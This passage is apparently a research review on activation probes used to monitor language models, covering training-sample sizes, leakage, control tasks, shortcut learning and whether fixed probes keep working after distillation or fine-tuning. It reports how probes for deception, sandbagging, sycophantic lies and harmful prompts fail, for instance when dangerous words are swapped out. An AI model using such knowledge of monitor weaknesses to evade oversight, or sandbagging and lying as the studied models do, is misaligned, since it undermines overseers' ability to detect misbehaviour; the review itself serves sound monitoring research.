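*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models, with eight random draws at each size. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. On Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, the high-stakes probes stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, and most of the harmful-reply probes stopped at 110 to 350. No instruction probe stopped before 350, and two were still improving at 590. These figures are for training data written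 to resemble the kinds of conversation in the tests. Cutting such data from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes, and by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

The instruction probes needed more data because failures to follow instructions come in very different forms, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a source. For any one kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples typically gave half of the possible improvement, whichever of the three properties the probe detected. But training on one kind of failure to follow instructions helped much less with the others, so a probe needed examples of each. A researcher who retrains an instruction probe on 80 examples may therefore get a poor result even if the model represents the property well.

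Positive examples are often scarce because a well-trained model rarely misbehaves. For a mean-difference probe with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the 2d/n in the formula becomes d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), which depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 20 positives, 5,000 negatives and noise in all 4,096 dimensions, AUROC is only 0.67, even though the classes are as far apart as before.

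Extra negatives help a little. In the same calculation, 20 positives and 20 negatives give an AUROC of 0.62. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports improvements of about this size in real models. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several types of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, using many negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best types by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the improvement was at most 0.007. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so probes may need more positives for subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

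The number of examples a probe needs may also change as the model changes. Njaradi and colleagues trained sentiment probes on successive checkpoints of the open Pythia models, after reducing the activations to their directions of greatest variance. With 2,000 labelled examples, probes on later checkpoints did best when fewer directions were kept. Using the same sample size and settings for the old and new models may therefore still favour one of them.

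### Choosing the best probe, and leakage

The test set can also be too small. With 50 test examples in each class, a measured AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose a researcher trains a new probe at each of a model's 80 layers and keeps the one with the best test score. If every probe had a true AUROC of 0.90 and their errors were independent, the chosen probe would be expected to score about 0.98 by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real advantage would be smaller. But a fixed probe gets no such advantage, because its layer and weights are already chosen, so this selection produces a fixed-retrained gap. Choosing the random seed or the penalty on the weights by test score has the same effect.

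The remedy is to make these choices on one set of examples and measure the result on another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. It picked the best layer for each dataset by AUROC on one benchmark, then validated those six probes further.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) chose layers by how well the activations clustered by emotion, not by probe score, but did not keep the choice fully separate from the held-out probe data. The paper therefore presents its probe scores as evidence that a linear classifier can recover the emotions, not as unbiased estimates of performance.

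Leakage occurs when training and test items overlap, for example because one is a paraphrase of the other or both come from the same conversation. A retrained probe can then do well by memorising training items. A fixed probe trained on an older dataset doesn't have this advantage, so leakage alone can produce a gap. Leakage can also favour the fixed probe if the test set includes prompts from its original training set. Checkervarty checked the generated conversations against the test sets for exact and near duplicates and found none. Related items, such as excerpts from one conversation, should all go on the same side of the split.

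### Retraining on the old model

The most direct way to measure the effect of sampling is to retrain the probe on the old model too. The researcher draws a new training sample of the size planned for the updated model, trains a probe on the old model's activations, and compares it with the fixed probe on held-out examples. The model hasn't changed, so any gap comes from the samples or the training procedure. Repeating this with, say, 20 samples gives the range of gaps to expect when the model stays the same. A gap on the updated model is worth investigating only if it falls outside this range.

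A learning curve plots the held-out score against the number of training examples. Checkervarty treats a curve as flat once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. If the curves for the old and new models are both flat and a gap remains, too little training data is unlikely to explain it. If the new model's curve is still rising, a low score doesn't show that the information is gone.

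### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also shuffle the training labels and train the probe again. The probe will probably still fit the training set, as Cover's result implies, but its AUROC on held-out examples should average 0.5 over many shuffles. The spread of those scores shows how far from 0.5 a probe can get by chance.

Shuffling each label separately doesn't reveal whether a probe is recognising conversations that have excerpts in both the training and test sets. Excerpts from the same conversation no longer share a label after the shuffle, so recognising the conversation doesn't help the probe. A researcher can test for this by giving all excerpts from a conversation the same random label. A probe that still scores above chance must be recognising conversations.

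Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied this idea to grammar. In an ordinary part-of-speech task, a probe might do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can solve this task only by memorising, so they judge a probe by its selectivity, its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks with similar part-of-speech accuracy.

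Control tasks have to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, activations from early in the model's reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One of their controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position, which left the success rate at each position unchanged. At the layers Mehrafarin and Konstas focus on, the real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. Each real probe and its control had the same penalty on the weights, so the difference does not come from different settings.

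Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, doubt that selectivity measures the right thing, because a control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words.

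*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity seemed misleading. A prompt-based probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random parts of speech, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a control task. They usually contain the word's identity, which is all the task requires. High control accuracy may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

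### Measuring how hard a property is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a good score, as well as the score itself. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the sender needs few bits.

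One version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help, so each label costs log₂ C bits for C equally likely classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, then retrain it on everything sent so far, and so on. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) gives the total as

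L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | activations, current probe)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over the later blocks.

For example, 1,000 labels from two classes could be split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If a probe on the old model then takes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label in the later blocks, the total is 400 bits. If a probe on the updated model takes 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 475. The property has become harder to extract from a small sample, but the final scores might not show this because both probes do equally well in the last block. Random labels would take 1,000 bits or more, because each confident wrong prediction adds many bits. Voita and Titov argue that the method avoids the tuning that a probe may need to achieve high selectivity.

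### A model that never learned the concept

Even a probe with plenty of data and no leakage may succeed because of features the network developed for other purposes. A fair baseline for the claim that training created a direction is therefore a network trained the same way but without examples of the concept. A probe on that network can score well above chance.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use this baseline in *Erased, but Not Gone* to study unlearning, which means trying to make a trained network forget particular data. They tried seven methods of removing one class from ResNet-18, an image network that they used to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They then froze each resulting network and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes with the original labels.

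| Network | New probe's accuracy on the forgotten class | Network's own accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Trained without the class | 45.1% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 13.6% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 0% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 0% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 0.02% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 0% |

A new probe identifies the class with 45.1% accuracy even in the network trained without it, presumably because features that describe the other classes also help with this one. This is a better baseline than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, which would make all seven methods seem to have left a lot of information behind. SCRUB's 46.0% is therefore no evidence that information about the class remains, whereas POUR-P's 83.4% is hard to explain without some trace of it. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR also come fairly close to the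 baseline, but they damaged the network more broadly. After UNSIR, a new probe read the nine remaining classes with only 23.9% accuracy.

There are two qualifications. The networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so the baseline network had seen more than the nine remaining classes. Yong and colleagues also do not mention holding out images to test the new linear layer. But that layer was trained on 50,000 images and takes only 512 numbers as input from ResNet-18's last hidden layer, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy.

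A network can score close to the baseline and still differ from it. Yong and colleagues compared the direction in which each network's average activation on the remaining classes had moved from the original. The cosine with the baseline's movement averaged 0.54 for a second network trained without the class, but was −0.28 for SCRUB.

For a comparison of fixed and retrained probes, the equivalent baseline is a copy of the old model given the same update without the examples relevant to the property. If a new probe does as well on that copy as on the updated model, those examples were not needed to make the property readable, even if the old probe fails on both.

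## Could the data have changed instead of the model?

A researcher who retrains a probe after a model update often collects new labelled examples, because the old ones are out of date or the monitor now has different users. The retrained probe then has two advantages over the fixed one. It learns from the new model's activations, and it learns from the same kind of data the researcher tests both probes on. The second advantage alone can make the retrained probe perform better, since researchers have found large performance gaps between probes on models whose weights never changed.

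### What can change in the data

The inputs may change while the property stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes long prompts and multi-turn conversations as shifts that activation probes handle poorly. New inputs can scatter differently within each class, which changes the best weights. In the correlated-noise example above, an update made the layer record prompt length. If a model already records length, new prompts that vary more in length can produce the same noise, and the same gap between the probes, without an update.

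The proportions of the classes may also change. This affects accuracy but not AUROC, as long as the mix of examples within each class stays the same. Suppose a probe flags 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 87.5% when half of the prompts are harmful and 81.5% when a tenth are. Retraining on the new proportions moves the offset b and recovers some accuracy, but in the Gaussian model the best direction doesn't depend on the proportions. If the mix within a class changes, AUROC can fall too, for example when harmful prompts used to be mostly about weapons and are now mostly about fraud.

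When the labels change meaning, a retrained probe has a different property to learn. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements count as lies in this dataset because they go against what the user expects. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This is unsurprising, because a probe that learned only whether a statement was true would also score true statements as lies, which would put its AUROC below 0.5 on the ordinary statements.

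Finally, further training changes the text a model writes. In a standard language model, the activation at a token depends only on the weights and the text up to that token, so a monitor applied to the model's responses will receive different activations even if the model represents any given text exactly as before. Duan avoided this problem in the main experiment by giving both models the same prompts and reading the activation at the last token of the prompt. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. If each model wrote its own responses in that check, the changed text may account for part of the difference.

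### Fixed probes that fail on an unchanged model

Truth probes have received the most attention. An informal post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reports on about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open model, covering every combination of 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers. Each probe was trained on up to 400 questions from one dataset and tested on all the others. A probe's score on a dataset is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes scored above 80%, and the most successful averaged 92.8%. These scores slightly overstate how well the probes generalise, because guessing also scores well above zero. If the best probe is right 90% of the time on a two-choice dataset, guessing scores 56%.

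Linear discriminant analysis produced a better probe than the plain mean difference for the dataset it was fitted on, but a worse one for the other datasets. This can happen because its weights cancel the noise in the training data, and another dataset may have different noise. So a fixed probe that was the best possible on its old data can be a poor choice for new data.

Peer-reviewed studies have also found that truth probes transfer imperfectly. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 EMNLP conference paper by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes failed on simple negations. Marks and Tegmark took this failure as a sign that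 such probes may respond to something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

In their own experiments, reported in a preprint, Ying and colleagues found a gap between fixed and retrained probes on a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the others. On sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected them well.

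When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So the model already had a direction that worked for every dataset. The probes trained on ordinary statements had found a different direction that worked equally well on their own training data. Someone who had found the gap described above after an update might have mistakenly concluded that the model had learned a second truth direction.

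This is also a reason to be cautious about angles between probes trained on different data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a workshop paper, found little similarity between linear classifiers trained on different tasks to predict whether a model's answer is correct. When they forced the classifiers to use few coordinates, the classifiers picked almost entirely different ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed directions for correct answers on science questions, school biology and common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. Cosines this low would look like a rotation of at least 72° if the directions came from an old model and a new one, but each pair came from the same model and differed only in the questions used.

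The relevant data include everything the model has read so far in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with right and wrong answers. They then put a conversation before the questions. When the conversation was about the model's own consciousness, the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones for questions on that topic, but ranked answers to general questions roughly as before. The same thing happened after a conversation about chakras, where the right answers are less open to dispute.

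The weights and the wording of the questions stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained the probe on examples that followed an instruction to give the opposite of every answer, so the probe is less likely to have merely tracked the answer the user wanted. The reversal occurred both when Gemma had taken part in the conversation and when it had only read a script it hadn't written.

Probes for deception can also reverse. In two informal posts, a researcher describes feeding responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The responses came from tests of role-played lying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On held-out examples from their own dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 transfers from one dataset to another, the mean was 0.468.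 Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in the five models, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing the sign of the scores would have given about 0.73 to 0.84, but finding out that the sign is wrong requires labelled examples from the new data.

The result also depended on which tokens the researcher averaged to get one activation per response. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a role-play probe scored 0.221 on sandbagging using the average over the whole response, and a separately trained probe scored 0.577 using only the last four tokens. When the researcher replaced every response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer, the whole-response score rose to 0.428 and the last-four-token score fell to 0.385. The experiment shows that a comparison between fixed and retrained probes should use the same tokens for both,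 but it doesn't establish what caused the reversal, because the replacement also removed the reasoning on which the deception labels were based and the final test used only one model.

### How a retrained probe can learn a shortcut

A probe trained on sandbagging responses had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in all five small models, even the one with a billion parameters. That is suspiciously high, since these models were reading another model's answers. The researcher also found that the question set an item came from predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The retrained probes may have recognised the question set instead of deception. Such a cue, which predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the concept, is called a shortcut.

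In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in probes that detect harmful prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but flagged only 0.4% to 43.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the failure came from poor ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones and how much came from the threshold.

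In their next, more informative test, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded those prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes had evidently learned how requests in the harmful datasets tend to be phrased. When asked directly, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly. Information about harm was therefore available to the models, but the probes could do well on their training data without it.

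Probes can also use format as a shortcut. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, so they could succeed by recognising multiple-choice layouts. Devbunova added test questions in a casual format and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, then trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. Both probes read activations from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as tests.

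| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe sorted prompts by format almost perfectly. It scored nearly all of the rewritten user requests above its threshold and all of the casual test questions below it, so its AUROC for telling these two groups apart can't be much above 0.055. The other probe's apparent success may also come from shortcuts. Its casual test questions came from a different dataset than the casual user messages, and another language model had rewritten the user requests. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources without detecting whether a prompt was a test.

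A dataset is worth checking for shortcuts before a probe is trained on it. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) does this for benchmarks of human and machine-written text. A classifier that used 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation rate, but no words had a macro-F1 (an average accuracy score over the classes, with a maximum of 1) of 0.833 to 0.997. Wang and colleagues found that simple word-counting classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on their data. A high score on such a test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it.

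To test whether a probe is responding to a suspected cue, one can change that cue and leave the rest of the text alone. In the peer-reviewed study *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) built pairs of harmful and safe sentences that differed only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that responded only to the presence of an extra word would treat "not" and "ttt" alike. In models whose activations had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, the replacement made the results worse, which suggests that the probes for those models were responding to more than the extra word.

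### Two models crossed with two datasets

The contributions of the model and the data can be separated by testing the fixed probe on every combination of the two. Suppose it has these AUROCs:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| **New model** | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The score falls by 0.17 in total, from 0.95 to 0.78. Changing the data lowers it by 0.15 with either model, and changing the model lowers it by 0.02 with either dataset. A researcher who had measured only the first and last scores might have attributed the whole drop to the model update.

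The same approach works for the gap between the fixed and retrained probes. Suppose a probe trained on the new model and new data scores 0.96, which makes the gap 0.18. The researcher can then train another probe on the new data using the old model's activations. If this probe also scores 0.96 on the new data, the gap was already 0.16 on the old model, and the update can explain at most 0.02. Retraining on the new model with the old data separately tests the advantage of training on the new model.

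Wang and colleagues ran a version of this design with base models and their instruction-tuned versions, training a separate probe on each. In three pairs of models, switching from familiar data to AdvBench lowered the probes' scores by 53 to 66 percentage points, whereas switching models changed them by at most 5 points. This shows that shortcuts affected the probes on both models in each pair, but because each model had its own probe, it doesn't show how well a fixed probe would work after instruction tuning.

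The split depends on the order of subtraction when the update affects the two datasets differently. Suppose the last score in the table were 0.60 instead of 0.78. If we change the data first, we attribute a loss of 0.15 to the data and 0.20 to the model. If we change the model first, we attribute 0.33 to the data and 0.02 to the model. Averaging the two orders gives 0.24 for the data and 0.11 for the model, but this hides the loss that appears only when both change. It is clearer to report a loss of 0.15 from the data alone, 0.02 from the model alone, and 0.18 from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction.

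Ying and colleagues' results suggest that such interactions occur in practice. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. For Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. If the probes did about equally well on ordinary statements in the base and chat versions, further training mainly harmed their transfer to sycophantic lies, and testing only on ordinary statements would have missed most of the harm.

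The scale also matters, because AUROC is compressed near 1. In the original table, the data and model losses add up exactly. Converted to separations with the formula given earlier, the four scores are 2.33 and 1.19 for the old model, and 2.09 and 1.09 for the new one. Changing the data lowers the separation by 1.14 with the old model and by 1.00 with the new one, so the loss attributed to the data depends slightly on whether the data or the model is changed first. The data account for most of the loss in both cases.

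### Giving both models identical text

For the design to work, both models must process exactly the same tokens, including any system prompt, earlier conversation and speaker markers. Any difference between their activations then comes from the weights, apart from small numerical differences. If the researcher applies the probe to responses, they can save each model's responses and run both models on both sets. The old model's responses serve as the old data and the new model's as the new data. Running a model on its own saved responses reproduces the activations it had while generating them, because the activations depend on the tokens and not on whether the model is generating or just processing them.

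The labels need more care, because some describe the model as well as the text. Ying and colleagues count an answer as a sycophantic lie only if the model gave a different answer before it saw the user's opinion, so the same words may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. For such properties, the researcher has to relabel the examples for each model, or use only examples where the label is the same for both. Otherwise the label's meaning changes between models, even with identical text.

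### Testing on a third dataset

The two-by-two design can show that most of a gap comes from the data, but it can't show whether the retrained probe has found the concept or a shortcut. To check, the researcher can test both probes on a third dataset that neither was trained on. Similarly, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared any two probes fairly by counting only the datasets that were new to both.

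Suppose that on the new model, the fixed probe scores 0.88 on the third dataset and the retrained probe scores 0.62. The retrained probe's advantage is then limited to data like its own, and it probably relies on a shortcut. If the scores are reversed, the retrained probe's direction generalizes more widely. The third dataset should contain both classes, so that AUROC can distinguish a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. It should also differ in format and source from the data used to train either probe. Several such datasets are better than one, because a single dataset may share a shortcut with the training data.

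If the retrained probe outperforms the fixed one, the researcher should also test its weights on the old model's activations for the same texts. If they work equally well there, the direction could already be read before the update, and the new examples only helped the researcher find it.

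## What happens to fixed probes when a model is trained further?

When two models process the same text, any difference in a fixed probe's scores comes from the models. Several researchers have measured this difference after ordinary further training, in which nobody rewarded or penalised the model for what a probe detected. Some fixed probes performed almost as well as before, while others fell to chance.

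### Probes that survived distillation

In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a model on text produced with a stronger one. DeepSeek did this to four openly available base models, using 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. The base models' original developers had also released an instruction-tuned chat version of each. This gave Tsatsos eight fine-tuned models on which to test probes trained on the four base models.

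The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" shares the word "kill" with the unsafe prompt "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each pairing one or two safe types with the unsafe prompts written to match them. He trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so a high score couldn't come from recognising a familiar type of prompt. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight groups. The "own probe" is retrained on the successor, using the same prompts and layer.

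| Successor | Rotation | Fixed probe on base model | Fixed probe on successor | Own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
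| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The fixed probes' scores fell by at most 0.011 and rose on five of the eight successors. The retrained probes still scored higher in every row, by 0.006 to 0.033. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the fixed probe improved from 0.899 to 0.926, but the retrained probe reached 0.951. This gap opened because the successor separates the classes better than the base model did, and the fixed probe captured only part of the improvement.

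Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The fixed probes' AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 from the base models to their successors. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the retrained probes' AUROC was about 0.06 higher than the fixed probes', although the fixed probes had again improved.

The probes may still have lost some performance. The confidence intervals on XSTest allow a loss of up to 0.045 for one distilled model, and they are too narrow because any two of the eight probes share six of their seven training groups. Tsatsos also gave every model the prompts as plain text, without the markers that a chat model normally receives around a user's message. This kept the tokens identical across models but tested the instruction-tuned models outside their usual format.

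### Why a large rotation can cost so little

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If the scatter were equal in every direction, the fixed probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, where θ is the angle of rotation. The worked example of a 30° rotation showed how little this can reduce AUROC.

The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Multiplying that separation by cos 35.1° (0.82) gives 1.71, which corresponds to a predicted AUROC of 0.886. The predicted drop from the base model's 0.908 is therefore only 0.022, and the measured drop was half that.

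The successor's better separation can fully offset the rotation. For the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, the same calculation gives the fixed probe a predicted AUROC of 0.932, compared with the 0.931 it scored on the base model. Its measured AUROC on the distilled model was 0.942.

On the four distilled models, in the order of the table, the fixed probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models. The instruction-tuned models do not show it consistently. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the fixed probe kept 88%, less than the 95% predicted from the angle.

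A fixed probe can keep more or less than cos θ if the scatter is unequal. Suppose a layer has two units, with variances of 1 and 16 within each class, and an update changes the difference between the class means from (3, 0) to (3, 2). This turns the difference by 34°, so by the cosine rule the fixed probe w = (1, 0) should keep 83% of the best possible separation. It actually keeps 99%, because its separation is still 3 and the best possible is √(9 + 4/16), or 3.04. The second unit is so noisy that retraining the probe to use it adds almost no separation.

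If the second unit's variance were 1/16 instead, the same 34° turn would raise the best separation to √(9 + 64), or 8.5. The fixed probe would capture only 35% of that, although its AUROC would still be 0.98. The share of the separation that a fixed probe misses after a rotation therefore depends on how much noise there is in the directions the class difference turns toward. This may explain why Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angles and the changes in AUROC, but the study did not measure that noise.

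Tsatsos also checked whether the harm direction had rotated unusually far by building 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels divided the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and the other three were based on whether the prompt was long, began with "How" or contained a capitalised word after the first. Under distillation, the harm direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-division directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the harm direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35° generally, so a rotation of that size isn't evidence that the model learned a new way to represent harm.

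### What did the surviving probes respond to?

A probe could keep working after an update because it responds to wording, which any successor model also has to process. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which used counts of three- to five-character sequences, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840, so their advantage there was as small as 0.03.

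The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts at their default threshold, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that they respond partly to the appearance of harm. To that extent, the fact that they still work on the successor models shows that those models represent alarming wording along much the same direction as before, which is a weaker result than showing that they still represent harm itself that way.

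The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. AUROC on OR-Bench had fallen by at most 0.015, so a shift in the scores probably explains much of the increase in false positives. A new threshold may have been enough to fix this, as with the probes that Shire and Kim tested.

### Probes that failed after fine-tuning

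Duan applied up to twelve kinds of update to each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that running it takes fewer computing resources. Others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Testing four properties at six layers, with five probes for each combination, produced 2,520 comparisons of a fixed probe's AUROC before and after an update.

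Quantization did little harm to fixed probes, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the 840 comparisons. Drops that large occurred in 43% of comparisons after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model. Fine-tuning left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70 in about one comparison in seven. Three safety fine-tunings with different random seeds gave similar results, so a single bad training run does not explain the drops.

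The damage depended heavily on the property being probed. The last column of the table uses the Gaussian formula to convert Duan's median AUROCs into approximate separations. All the figures include the quantizations, which were mostly harmless.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Falls of 0.05 or more | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |
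| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Harmful prompt | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |

Large falls in AUROC were seven times as common for personal information as for XSTest. The median loss, measured as a share of the separation, differed by a factor of only about four, because a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.993 can lose a lot of separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05.

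The table also helps reconcile Duan's results with Tsatsos's. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes survived best. Tsatsos's conclusion might have been less encouraging with Duan's data on personal information. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference, since distillation on 800,000 samples is a heavier intervention than training a few small matrices.

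The subject of the fine-tuning data also does not fully explain which probes fail. The XSTest probes stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals and safety. In a smaller set of tests, the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, while the harmful-prompt probes lost only 0.017 after fine-tuning on privacy data.

### Reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on Olmo-3-7B, using checkpoints its developers released from 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the fixed probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one. Each test prompt assigned a task to each of several entities, added distracting words and then asked for one entity's task. The probes had to pick that task from a pool of 25.

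Retraining recovered 0.078 of the fixed probe's loss but not the other 0.072. Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly don't attribute the first part to rotation and the second to lost information. A refitted probe may also decline because the information has become harder to learn from a limited sample, or because part of it is no longer linear. Refitted probes showed no detectable trend in another of their measurements on the same training run, so it isn't certain how much they declined, if at all.

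The 0.078 gap needn't come from rotation either, because a translation of the activations can also lower accuracy. A probe that chooses among 25 tasks has a weight vector wₖ for each task and picks the task with the highest score. If training adds the same vector t to every activation, the score for task k changes by wₖ·t. This raises some tasks' scores relative to others, so accuracy can fall even though no direction has rotated. Refitting only the 25 offsets, with the weight vectors fixed, would show how much of the gap a translation can explain.

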